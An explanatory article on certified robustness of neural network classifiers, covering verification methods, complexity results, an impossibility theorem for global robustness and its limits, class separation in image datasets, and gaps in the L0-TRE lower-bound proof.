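# Certified robustness of neural networks over finite and restricted input sets

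## What a robustness certificate says, and about which inputs

A robustness certificate is a proof that a neural network's output does not change, or stays correct, for every input in a stated set. In most published work, the network classifies images and the set is a small neighbourhood of a single image. The set can also be a list of ten thousand records, all sensor readings within given ranges, or every picture a camera could take of one known scene. The choice of set affects how hard the proof is and how useful it is to someone who relies on the network.

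### Classifiers, adversarial examples and distance

A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns one score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. Here f(x) denotes the scores on input x, and F(x) denotes the predicted class. A neural network computes f in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed vector, and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. In this literature, that function is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

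Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network small enough to write out. It has two inputs and three ReLUs, and it computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂),

which always equals the larger of x₁ and x₂. With other weights in the same layout, a second network of Bollig's returns 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93). That looks like a rough maximum, but nobody can tell from the weights what function it is. Networks in use can have millions of weights.

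An adversarial example is an input close to a given one that the network puts in a different class. For image classifiers, the change can be too small for a person to see. Researchers have proposed many training methods to prevent this, but stronger attacks later broke most of the heuristic ones, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). A failed attack shows only that one search found no adversarial example, whereas a certificate rules out every attack that stays inside the stated set, including attacks not yet invented.

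Defining "close" requires a measure of distance, and three are common. The L0 distance counts how many features differ between two inputs, regardless of the size of each difference. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single feature. L1, the sum of the sizes of all the changes, is less common. A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance, called the radius, of a centre. Cohen and colleagues calculate that an L2 change of 1.0 to an image could alter one pixel by its full range of 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

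### One "for all", several ranges

The input domain is the set of all inputs the network can accept, whether or not they could occur in use. The input set contains the inputs that a particular guarantee covers, and it may be far smaller.

Local robustness at an input v, with radius ε, is the statement

for all x in the input domain: if ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε, then F(x) = F(v).

Global robustness on an input set R is

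for all x and x′ in R: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then F(x) = F(x′).

A region property, the general form in the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* by Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), is

for all x in X: f(x) lies in Y.

The third form contains the other two. Take X to be the norm ball around v, and Y to be the score lists in which class F(v) comes top, and the result is local robustness. For global robustness, run two copies of the network side by side, let X be all pairs of inputs from R that lie within ε of each other, and let Y be the pairs of score lists with the same winner. So the logical shape stays put, and what varies is the range of the "for all": one ball, every close pair, or any region someone cares to describe. (When R is the whole input domain no useful classifier can meet the global condition, since some inputs always sit next to a boundary between classes.)

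"Robustness on R" can refer to the global formula above or to Bollig's slightly different definition, in which x ranges over R but x′ may be any input within ε of x, inside R or not. The difference matters, for example, when R is a finite list whose members all lie more than ε apart. Every classifier then satisfies the global formula, because no two members are close enough for its condition to apply, but Bollig's definition still requires local robustness at each listed point.

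The robustness formulas also don't include the correct label. They only compare the network's outputs with each other, so a network that calls a dog a cat throughout the ball passes. Correctness has to be specified through Y, using a label or rule from outside the network. This is easy for one labelled image. Certified accuracy, the usual summary figure, counts the test images that are both correctly classified and provably robust. Specifying correctness for all images of dogs is very hard, and Bollig remarks that anyone who could write down what makes a picture one of a dog would probably not need the network.

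### Three assumptions about the inputs

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, distinguish three views of which inputs count. Under the first, every point in the input domain counts, as in the formula for local robustness above.

The second adds a predicate, ξ(x), a condition that is true of the admissible inputs and false of the rest:

for all x: if ξ(x) and ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε, then F(x) = F(v).

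In a loan classifier, ξ might exclude applicants whose age is negative or less than their years of employment. An adversarial example that violates ξ no longer refutes the robustness claim.

Under the third assumption, inputs come from a probability distribution, which someone either specifies or estimates from training data. The guarantee then holds with a stated confidence over samples from that distribution. It does not cover every input, so the network can still fail on a rare one.

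A certificate for a set of inputs also holds for every subset, so a proof that covers the whole norm ball covers the realistic images in it. A counterexample in the ball, however, may lie outside the subset. If the only adversarial examples near a photograph are patterns of pixel noise that no camera produces, the network is not robust over the whole ball but could still be robust over the realistic images. Restricting the input set can therefore give a true and useful guarantee when none holds for the full ball, provided that ξ admits every input that will occur in use. If ξ leaves some of them out, the proof is still valid but does not protect the user against those inputs.

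Izza and Marques-Silva observe that tools based on automated reasoning assume unconstrained inputs. This assumption is more a habit than a technical limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the yearly contest for such tools. The contest's file format allows the input condition to combine constraints with "and" and "or", so it can describe a union of boxes as easily as a single box. Writing a good ξ is harder, and nobody has a ready formula for photographs.

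### Four ways to get a certificate

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network or to find an input that violates the property. A sound verifier never certifies a false property, so an attack program that reports "robust" whenever its search fails is not sound. A complete verifier always proves or disproves the property, given enough time, while an incomplete one may return "unknown".

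*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) treats local robustness as a minimisation problem, which is to find the lowest value anywhere in the ball of the true class's score minus a rival's score. If this minimum is above zero for every rival, the network is certified robust on the ball. A method that finds the exact minimum is complete, while one that finds only a lower bound is still sound but will sometimes fail to certify a robust network.

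**Exact solvers** use the fact that a ReLU is either on or off. For example, they can prove that the output of Bollig's maximum network never exceeds 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Since x₂ is never negative here, the second ReLU passes x₂ through and the third returns zero. Only the first can be either on or off, so the proof needs just two cases, both linear. If it is on, the output is (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁, which is at most 1. If it is off, the output is x₂, which is also at most 1. With k undecided ReLUs there may be 2ᵏ cases, so a practical solver has to rule out most of them without examining each one. *Reluplex* (2017), an early exact solver, did this by extending satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a technique for checking logical formulas that contain arithmetic. It was tested on a set of networks for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Other solvers translate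 the network into a mixed-integer linear program, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU. These methods are sound and complete in theory, but slow on large networks.

**Bound propagation** pushes a range of possible values through the network one layer at a time, without splitting into cases. In the same example, the first and second terms each lie between 0 and 1, so the interval bound on the output is 2. This bound is loose because it ignores that x₂ appears in both terms with opposite signs. A better version uses linear expressions instead of intervals. It replaces the undecided ReLU with the straight line (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, which lies on or above it everywhere in the range, and the bound drops to 1.5. Both bounds are correct, but neither proves the claim, so the verifier answers "unknown". Bound propagation is sound but incomplete. Branch and bound fixes this by splitting the problem whenever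 the bound is too loose and bounding each part again. One split on the first ReLU is enough to prove the claim in the example. The tool α,β-CROWN, which combines the two techniques and runs on graphics processors, placed first among thirteen in the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues score a correct answer at 10 points and an incorrect one at minus 150, which suggests how much more the field values soundness than coverage.

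**Lipschitz bounds** use a number K for each class score, an upper limit on how much that score can change per unit of change in the input. If the winning class j leads class i by more than (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε, no change of size ε can close the gap. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, compute K by multiplying together the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch a vector. They can do this in advance, so certifying a new input takes very little computation. The product is often loose. For the maximum network it is about 3.2, while the true L2 value is 1. Leino and colleagues therefore train networks to have small bounds, and on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they certified 63% of test images at an L2 radius of 1.58. The method is sound but incomplete.

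**Randomized smoothing** changes the classifier. It takes any base classifier f and builds from it a new one, g, whose prediction at x is the class that f returns most often when random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ hits the input. If f picks the top class with probability at least p_A, and any other class with probability at most p_B, then g is constant within the L2 radius

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

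where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The radius depends on the input. With two classes and σ = 0.5, an image that keeps its class under 99% of the noise gets a radius of about 1.16, and one that keeps it under 80% gets about 0.42. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger ball follows from those two probabilities alone. Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a neural network, however, so the method estimates them from samples, and the certificate is sound only with high probability, say 99.9%. It is also incomplete, and it covers g, not f. In exchange it needs no knowledge of how f works inside. That let Cohen and colleagues certify 49% of test images at radius 0.5 on ImageNet, a photograph collection with a thousand classes, at a time when no other certified method had been shown to work there.

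### Why exact answers are expensive

Exact verification of a ReLU network means determining whether any input that meets the input condition produces a forbidden output. Deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a violating input is easy to check once found, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists expect that no such algorithm exists. Proving that there is no violating input is coNP-complete and no easier. Katz and colleagues, who built Reluplex, first claimed the NP-completeness result. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in both halves of that proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with a single layer. Their argument also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of on-off patterns, because once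 each ReLU is fixed as on or off, the remaining problem is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently.

Approximation does not avoid this hardness in general. The maximum safe radius of an input is the largest radius at which its norm ball contains no adversarial example, and Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a constant fraction of it. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) cites a proof by Soltanalian that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, the hardness persists when random noise is added to every parameter, so it does not depend on extremely precise weights. These are worst-case results, and verifiers do solve many individual instances.

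Shrinking an input region does not make verification easy. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) shows that verification stays coNP-hard, for two-layer networks with a single output, on every input set that contains an open set, meaning any set with a solid ball inside it, however small. A finite list contains no such ball, and the verifier can simply run the network on each member and check the outputs. The running time of this enumeration grows with the length of the list and hardly at all with the number of ReLU patterns. Every digital input domain is finite, but it can be too large to enumerate. For example, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels.

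Another advantage of enumeration is that it accounts for rounding in the deployed network, whereas most verifiers reason about an ideal network that computes with real numbers. Rounding depends on the precision used. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the behaviour of the deployed versions. Running the deployed program on each listed input avoids this problem if the hardware gives the same result every time. Parallel hardware does not always do so, because it may add numbers in a varying order.

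Several kinds of input set lie between one norm ball and the whole input domain, and they call for different methods. A finite set of points, such as a test set, can be checked one point at a time. Regions drawn around clusters of labelled data include every point within their boundaries, so they need a verifier. A grid is finite and regular, and may come with a table of correct outputs. The images that a known scene can produce form a thin, curved set inside the space of all images, and a few numbers, such as the camera's coordinates, describe each one. Sequences of tokens, the word-like units of text that language models read, are discrete, and their number grows exponentially with length. The last kind is the part of the domain where the network's confidence is above a threshold, so its boundary depends on the network.

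## Why no useful classifier is robust at every point

Only a classifier that gives every input the same class can be robust over the whole input domain. Leino and colleagues noted this in 2021, and then designed networks that can decline to answer. In 2023, Izza and Marques-Silva proved it, drew consequences for local robustness and for certificates, and concluded that efforts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile". Their result is correct, but it does not justify such a broad conclusion.

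### The proof

Take a classifier F on real-valued features that uses at least two classes, and pick inputs a and b with F(a) ≠ F(b). The points on the straight segment between them are

z(t) = a + t(b − a), for t from 0 to 1.

On the segment from a to b, let t* be the value of t at which the first unbroken stretch of class F(a) ends. This value exists because b has a different class. Points of class F(a) lie at z(t*) or arbitrarily close before it, and points of another class lie at z(t*) or arbitrarily close after it. Every ball around z(t*) therefore contains points of different classes, so local robustness fails at z(t*) for every positive radius, and so does global robustness.

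A shorter argument works for a fixed radius ε. If the segment from a to b is cut into steps no longer than ε, the class must change across at least one step, because a and b have different classes. Bisection finds such a step by running the classifier at the midpoint, keeping a half whose ends have different classes, and repeating until that half is no longer than ε. Two greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, are at most 28 apart in L2 distance, so fifteen halvings bring the distance below 0.001.

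Neither argument depends on F being a neural network. Both apply to a decision tree, a person sorting photographs, and a perfectly correct rule, such as one that classifies water as hot at 40 degrees or above.

Digital inputs take separate values, so two different inputs cannot be arbitrarily close, and the result needs a minimum radius. If the features are categories, such as colour or country, and the distance is L0, then a ball with a radius below 1 contains only its centre, and every classifier is robust at every point. With a radius of 1 or more, we can turn an input a into an input b of a different class by changing one feature at a time. Each change covers an L0 distance of 1, and the class has to change at one or more of these steps. If the features are numbers rounded to multiples of δ, the same argument works for any radius of at least δ, moving one feature by δ at a time. So every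 classifier of 8-bit greyscale images that uses at least two classes, however it was trained, gives different classes to some pair of images that differ by one brightness level in one pixel.

### A classifier with one feature

Izza and Marques-Silva illustrate the result with a classifier that has a single feature and five training points. The points 0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to class 0, and the points 0.7 and 1.0 belong to class 1. A standard software library fits a line to these data, and the resulting classifier predicts class 1 when

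0.93198992x − 0.64735516 ≥ 0,

which means when x is at least about 0.6946. It classifies all five training points correctly. At 0.6946 itself no radius is safe, because inputs just below it get the other class. The training point 0.7 is safe only to a radius of 0.0054.

That tiny margin comes from the training method, not the theorem. A useful classifier must have a boundary somewhere, and every threshold has a point with no safe radius, but a threshold at 0.55, halfway between 0.4 and 0.7, is safe to just under 0.15 at all five training points. The library's printed coefficients are exactly what ridge regression, which fits a line while penalising steep slopes, produces if class 0 is coded as −1, class 1 as +1 and the penalty is 1. The fitted line always passes through the average of the data, at x = 0.48 and a label of −0.2, so flattening the line moves the threshold, where it crosses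 zero, to the right. Without the penalty, the slope rises from 0.93 to 2.52 and the threshold moves to 0.5595, which leaves every training point safe to at least 0.14.

### A test on binarized networks

Izza and Marques-Silva also searched for counterexamples in 13 binarized neural networks, which restrict their internal signals to two values and are therefore easier for a logic solver to handle than ordinary networks. Eight of them classify MNIST digits, and five classify the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. Izza and Marques-Silva wrote two copies of each network into one formula, required the two inputs to be close and the predicted classes to differ, and gave the formula to a solver. They used the smallest meaningful radii for rounded inputs, which are one feature under L0 and one rounding step under L∞.

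All 26 searches found a pair. On a laptop, they took from 0.13 to 158 seconds, and 22 took less than six seconds.

The theorem guarantees this outcome for any classifier with two classes, so the experiment shows how fast the solver is but little about how fragile the networks are. Judging by their labels, some of the networks were trained against adversarial examples and others were not, but the test cannot distinguish them because every classifier must fail it. The formula also doesn't require either input to look like a digit or a photograph. For MNIST, the rounding step is 0.61, more than half of the usual brightness range from 0 to 1, so the two inputs in an L∞ pair need not look alike. Under L0, the halving search finds such a pair without a solver. It takes two MNIST images with different predicted classes and considers the sequence of images made by changing the first into the second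 one pixel at a time. Ten runs of the network are enough to find two neighbours in that sequence with different classes. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 features, it takes twelve.

### Whether certification is futile

Izza and Marques-Silva direct much of their criticism at the verification competition, whose organisers sampled images from existing datasets and asked whether each network was robust around them. They argue that a "robust" verdict means only that the sample missed the points where the network is not robust, and that such results are "necessarily incorrect".

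This criticism confuses a claim about one input with a claim about all of them. The one-feature classifier is constant within 0.005 of the input 0.7, whatever happens at 0.6946, but it is not constant within 0.005 of every input. The competition's robustness problems likewise concern the balls around particular images. The criticism does apply to anyone who reports such results as "this network is robust" without specifying the inputs.

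Izza and Marques-Silva themselves rely on certificates at single points. In the constructive half of their paper, they use verifiers to explain the prediction at an input v by finding features whose values guarantee the class for all inputs within ε of v. Their algorithm starts with every feature fixed at its value in v. It frees one feature at a time and uses the verifier to search for an adversarial example within ε that changes only free features. If the verifier finds one, the algorithm fixes the feature again. Otherwise the feature stays free. After one pass, the features still fixed are enough to guarantee the class, and none of them is superfluous. An MNIST image takes 784 verifier calls, and the guarantee depends on the verifier being right each time it reports no adversarial example. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) continues this line of work.

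Marques-Silva later made a more moderate claim. In *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), he writes that local robustness can be correctly decided and global robustness cannot, so that robustness can only be validated against a predetermined number of test cases. That is close to what the proof supports. (Strictly, the global question over the whole domain is easy to decide, since the answer for any useful classifier is no.)

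Izza and Marques-Silva also attack a stricter definition than the one they quote. The quoted definition, from Cohen and colleagues, calls a classifier certifiably robust if, for any input x, one can easily obtain a guarantee that its prediction is constant "within some set around" x. Izza and Marques-Silva formalise this with a single radius ε for all inputs, but the set can depend on x. In randomized smoothing, for example, its radius shrinks to zero as the two leading classes approach a tie. In the one-feature example, the safe radius at x is the distance from x to 0.6946, which is positive everywhere except at 0.6946 itself. Taken literally, the quoted definition still fails there, because no ball around that point has a constant class, but this is a much smaller failure than "robustness cannot be certified" suggests.

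With a fixed radius, however, very many inputs can be unsafe. Suppose a classifier checks whether the average brightness of a 28 by 28 image is above one half, and every pixel is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The averages then have a standard deviation of only about 0.01 around one half, so changing each pixel by at most 0.031 is enough to flip the class of more than 99% of these images. The average brightness of photographs varies far more, so the same classifier would be robust on many more of them. The proof shows that some unsafe inputs exist, but not how many of the inputs that matter are unsafe. Sampling from a dataset is a reasonable way to estimate that number.

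Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, raise the stronger objection that a user cannot tell from a certificate whether someone has already tampered with the input. A certificate does not check the prediction against a correct label, so an adversarial example can have one of its own. Their example is a randomized classifier that outputs the same class with probability 0.75 at every input. Smoothing certifies it everywhere, with a radius of about 0.67σ, although it is useless as a classifier. They add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search, and they recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. These problems limit what a user can conclude from a certificate, but they do not make the certificate false.

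### The exact condition for a restricted input set

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Izza and Marques-Silva, but several groups have avoided the impossibility by changing the property they check. *Beyond Robustness* (2021), a paper on tree-based classifiers, describes stability over the whole feature space as "often too strong" and presents an analysis that finds a part of the space where the classifier is stable. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a probabilistic program to generate meaningful inputs at random and estimates robustness over those. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) still covers a wide range of inputs but exempts predictions below a certain confidence. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) lists several competing definitions of global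 robustness and calls for a precise one.

Izza and Marques-Silva leave constrained inputs to future work, but their argument can be adapted to give an exact condition. The proof walks along a segment, and if the input set R is restricted, the segment may leave R. What matters is whether one can get from a to b in short steps without leaving it. Link two members of R if they lie within ε of each other, and put two members in the same group if a chain of links connects them. Then

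F is globally robust on R at radius ε if and only if F is constant on each group.

If F is constant on each group, then it is globally robust on R, because any two members within ε of each other are linked and so belong to the same group. Conversely, suppose F is globally robust on R. Any two members of the same group are joined by a chain of links, and F assigns the same class to both ends of each link, so it assigns the same class to both members.

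The earlier results follow from this. If every combination of real-valued features is allowed, all inputs form one group at any radius, so only a constant classifier is robust at every point. A grid with spacing δ also forms one group when ε is at least δ. When ε is smaller than δ, each grid point is its own group, so every classifier is robust at every point.

A restriction therefore helps only if it splits the inputs into pieces more than ε apart. Removing absurd inputs may not do this. For example, a rule that excludes loan applicants with negative ages still admits applicants whose incomes differ by a cent. If steps of at most ε connect all the admissible applicants, any classifier that accepts some and rejects others must accept one applicant and reject another within ε of the first, which a lender with an income threshold would not consider a fault.

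For a finite list with correct labels, a classifier can be both correct and globally robust on the list exactly when every two points with different labels are more than ε apart. If a group contains two labels, the label must change somewhere along the chain, so some link joins two points with different labels.

In the one-feature example, that pair is 0.4 and 0.7. Thresholds of 0.6946 and 0.55 both classify the five points correctly, so both classifiers are globally robust on the list at every radius below 0.3. This version of the property doesn't cover inputs between the listed points, so it doesn't distinguish a margin of 0.0054 from one of almost 0.15.

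A stricter definition, which requires local robustness at each listed point, captures that difference but needs twice the separation between classes. Leino and colleagues prove that if a classifier is locally robust at radius ε at two points and gives them different classes, the points are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise the midpoint would be within ε of both points and would need two classes. The best common radius for the five points is therefore just under half of 0.3, and the threshold at 0.55 achieves it.

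### How far apart the classes are in image datasets

Whether real data leave enough room for robust classifiers can be measured. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) computed the distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine. The table gives the smallest distances they found, in L∞ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, next to the typical attack radius.

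| Dataset | Closest training pair with different labels | Closest test and training pair with different labels | Typical attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

The gap between training classes is about 3 times the attack radius for SVHN and 36 times for Restricted ImageNet. Local robustness needs a gap of twice the radius. SVHN's attack radius is 0.031, so it needs a gap of 0.062. Its actual gap is 0.094, which leaves a fairly small margin.

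Yang and colleagues excluded three of SVHN's 73,257 examples from these figures. Two were copies of the same image, one labelled 1 and the other 5, and the third was noisy and mislabelled. The figures also exclude three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images from Restricted ImageNet. If two copies of an image have different labels, the smallest distance is zero and no classifier can be right about both.

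Yang and colleagues then prove that separation is sufficient. Suppose that any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and that a classifier assigns every possible input to the class with the nearest member. Each of the separated inputs starts at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. If it moves by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the prediction does not change. On the five training points of the one-feature example, this rule puts the threshold at 0.55.

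A correct and robust classifier therefore exists for each of the cleaned training sets, but ordinary training does not find it. Yang and colleagues trained a standard network on CIFAR-10 that classified 100.00% of the training images correctly. The closest pair of training images with different labels is 0.212 apart, so any classifier that gets every training image right is globally robust on that list at the attack radius of 0.031. For a list of images this well separated, the global formula checks little more than accuracy. The network satisfies the formula, yet their attack succeeded within that radius on every training and test image, so the network is not locally robust at any point of the list.

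On CIFAR-10, adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, produced a network that correctly classified about 93% of attacked training images but only 44% of attacked test images. The best test result in these experiments was 52%, from a related method combined with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. When Yang and colleagues also trained a network on the test images, it withstood 99.99% of the attacks on them. Networks can evidently represent such a classifier, so Yang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to generalising from the training images to new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) supports this explanation and emphasises the amount of training data. All these percentages come from attacks, not certificates, so the true share of robust images may be lower.

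The distances also depend on the sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured collections of images, not every image each class could produce. Adding images can reduce the smallest distance between two classes but never increase it, so the gaps in the table are upper limits on the true gaps between classes.

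## A finite test set: the average number of pixels that can change safely

Because a test set is finite, a program can find how much change each image tolerates and combine the results. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) did this in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, using L0 distance, which counts the pixels that differ between two images. Their tool, L0-TRE, estimates the maximum safe radius of each test image, and they call the average of these radii the network's "global robustness".

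L0 distance is a suitable measure when an attacker can change a few pixels by any amount but cannot change the rest. In the 2019 conference version, Ruan and colleagues suggest it as a stand-in for physical attacks such as a sticker on a street sign. But a sticker covers adjacent pixels, and usually more of them than a few-pixel attack changes, so later researchers treat patches as a separate problem. People tolerate scattered changes well. In an experiment Ruan and colleagues cite, nearly all of 349 participants recognised images with fewer than 5.61% of their pixels distorted, which is about 44 pixels of an MNIST digit.

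### What the average measures

Global robustness usually concerns pairs of close inputs, whereas Ruan and colleagues' figure is an average of local results. Its guarantee covers only the test images and versions of them with a few pixels changed. Applying the figure to new images requires a statistical argument about how the test set was sampled.

The average is also a poor guide to individual images in the test set. Suppose a network tolerates three changed pixels on 99 images out of 100 and none on the last. Its average is 2.97, although changing one pixel can change the prediction on the last image. A second network that tolerates two changed pixels on every image averages only 2, but it is safer for anyone who needs all 100 predictions to withstand a change to any one pixel. Ruan and colleagues propose comparing networks by this average, so they would rank the first network as more robust.

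Ruan and colleagues' measure averages the radii over the images, so the weakest image counts no more than any other. The 2019 version describes the measure as one that "aims to capture the worst case local robustness" among a set of inputs, but only the individual radii describe worst cases, since each allows for the most damaging choice of pixels and brightness values. The minimum radius would give a guarantee for the whole list. Certified accuracy would also be more informative than the average, and it takes the correct labels into account, which the average does not.

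### How L0-TRE searches

Let c_j(x) be the network's confidence in class j on input x, scaled so that the confidences of all classes add up to 1. If j is the class of the original image x₀, the loss for a set T of pixels is

S(T) = c_j(x₀) − min c_j(x),

where the minimum is over all images x that differ from x₀ only in the pixels of T. L0-TRE estimates this loss for every set of t pixels, starting with t = 1, and uses the results to bound the safe radius from both sides:

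1. For each set of t pixels, try a grid of brightness values and keep the combination that lowers the confidence in class j the most.
2. Rank the sets by loss of confidence, largest first.
3. Apply the changes from the first set in the ranking. If the class stays the same, raise the lower bound on the safe radius to t. If it flips, record t − 1 as the maximum safe radius and stop.
4. To get an upper bound, add the changes from the second set, then the third, and so on, until the class flips. Then undo any changes that the flip does not need, and count the pixels that still differ.
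5. If the two bounds have not met, increase t by one and repeat.

Ruan and colleagues call the method "anytime" because a user can stop it after any round and still get an answer. The estimate is the midpoint between the two bounds, and the margin of error is half the gap between them. Averaging the bounds over the images gives an interval for the whole test set.

The number of pixel sets limits how far the search can go. The experiments used a grid step of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or four values per pixel. The table shows the number of sets and the number of network runs required per image.

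| Pixels changed (t) | Sets, 14 by 14 image | Network runs | Sets, 28 by 28 image | Network runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 784 | 784 | 3,136 |
| 2 | 19,110 | 305,760 | 306,936 | 4.9 million |
| 3 | 1,235,780 | 79 million | 80,007,984 | 5.1 billion |

L0-TRE packs many changed images into one array and passes them to a graphics processor together. The network still has to evaluate every image in the array, although Ruan and colleagues count this as a single query. Allowing all 784 pixels to change would take 5⁷⁸⁴ runs, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. This count shows only that one particular search is slow, though Ruan and colleagues present it as a proof that the problem is NP-hard. For ReLU networks, NP-hardness does follow from the results on exact verification, because a network tolerates changes to all of an image's pixels only if it gives every possible image the same class.

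### How much a grid can miss

A grid search tests only some of the possible brightness values, so the true minimum may lie between them. A Lipschitz bound limits how far below the tested minimum it can be. Suppose c_j changes by at most K per unit of L2 distance. With a grid step of ε, every brightness value lies within ε/2 of a tested one, so every combination of t values lies within (ε/2)√t of a tested combination in L2 distance. Therefore

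tested minimum − true minimum ≤ K · (ε/2) · √t.

At ε = 0.25, the error is at most 0.125K for one pixel and 0.177K for two. Halving the step halves the error but multiplies the number of runs by 2ᵗ. Ruan and colleagues state the theorem for a general distance, but it would be useless with L0, which counts any difference in a pixel as 1, however small, so a finer grid would not reduce the distance between an input and its nearest grid point.

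### Two gaps in the proof of the lower bound

Ruan and colleagues claim that if L0-TRE reports a lower bound of l, no change to l or fewer pixels can flip the class. Their proof assumes that an adversarial example exists and argues that the search would have found it, but this argument has two gaps.

The first is that the adversarial example may lie between grid points. For example, a classifier might change its answer only when one particular pixel has a brightness between 0.40 and 0.45. A grid with the values 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 misses that range, as does one with 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. L0-TRE would report that changing one pixel is safe, although 13 of the 256 levels of an ordinary greyscale image fall in the range and change the class. The Lipschitz bound limits this kind of error, but the algorithm doesn't use that bound when raising the lower bound. It only checks whether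 the class has changed at the worst tested point.

The bound could repair the test. If Kᵢ and K_j are the Lipschitz constants for classes i and j, the lower bound is sound when class j leads each rival i by more than (Kᵢ + K_j)(ε/2)√t at every grid point. This condition is demanding because no lead can exceed 1. For one pixel and a step of 0.25, it can hold only if Kᵢ + K_j is below 8. For digital images, a simpler remedy at t = 1 is to try all 255 other values of each pixel. This needs no Lipschitz constant and takes 199,920 runs for an MNIST image, but trying all pairs of pixels takes about 20 billion.

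The second gap would remain even with an infinitely fine grid. L0-TRE ranks pixel sets by how much confidence the original class loses, but the prediction flips only when another class has higher confidence, so the set with the largest loss may not produce a flip even when another set does. Suppose a three-class network gives an image the confidences 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Changing pixel A produces 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, and the first class still wins. Changing pixel B produces 0.42, 0.50 and 0.08, and the second class wins. Pixel A causes the larger loss, so the algorithm checks A, finds no flip and reports that changing any single pixel is safe. The error in the proof is the inference that if one set flips the class, any set with a larger loss must flip it too.

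This mistake cannot happen with two classes, because one class gains exactly the confidence that the other loses. It also cannot happen if the first set in the ranking leaves the original class with more than half of the confidence, because every other tested change leaves it with at least as much. With ten classes, however, the original class can have the highest confidence at only slightly above 0.1, so the mistake is possible over a wide range of confidences. The tool could avoid it by checking for a flip at every grid point, which would need no further runs because the network has already computed the confidences of all classes there.

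Both gaps can make the lower bound too high but never too low, so L0-TRE is not a sound verifier. The upper bound does not have this problem, because it comes with an adversarial example that anyone can check by running the network on it.

### What the experiments found

Ruan and colleagues trained one network on MNIST digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels and tested 5,300 images with t up to 3. The estimated average was 1.97 pixels after the first round and 2.1 after the last. They conclude that the first round, which takes less than 0.1 seconds per image, approximates the average well, with a relative error below 7%.

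That 7% is the difference between two estimates, and nobody could have known it after the first round. At t = 1 the algorithm cannot raise any image's lower bound above 1, so with a midpoint of 1.97, the interval between the average bounds ran from at most 1 to at least 2.94. The method's reported margin of error was about half the estimate. Later rounds narrowed the interval considerably. For one image, which Ruan and colleagues chose as a worst case, the first upper bound was 27 pixels, and the gap between the bounds fell from 26 to 1 when t rose from 1 to 2.

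It is also unclear whether 2.1 is the average number of safe changes. The 2018 definition of a norm ball excludes inputs at exactly distance d, so an image whose class first flips at three changes has a maximum safe radius of 3, but the algorithm records 2. If 2.1 is the average number of changes needed to flip the class, only 1.1 pixels on average can change safely.

Very different per-image values can give an average this low. For example, the average is also 2.1 if 30 images flip only when all 196 pixels change and 5,270 flip after a single change. Ruan and colleagues plot the bounds for each image. These plots show nothing so extreme, and they are more useful than the average.

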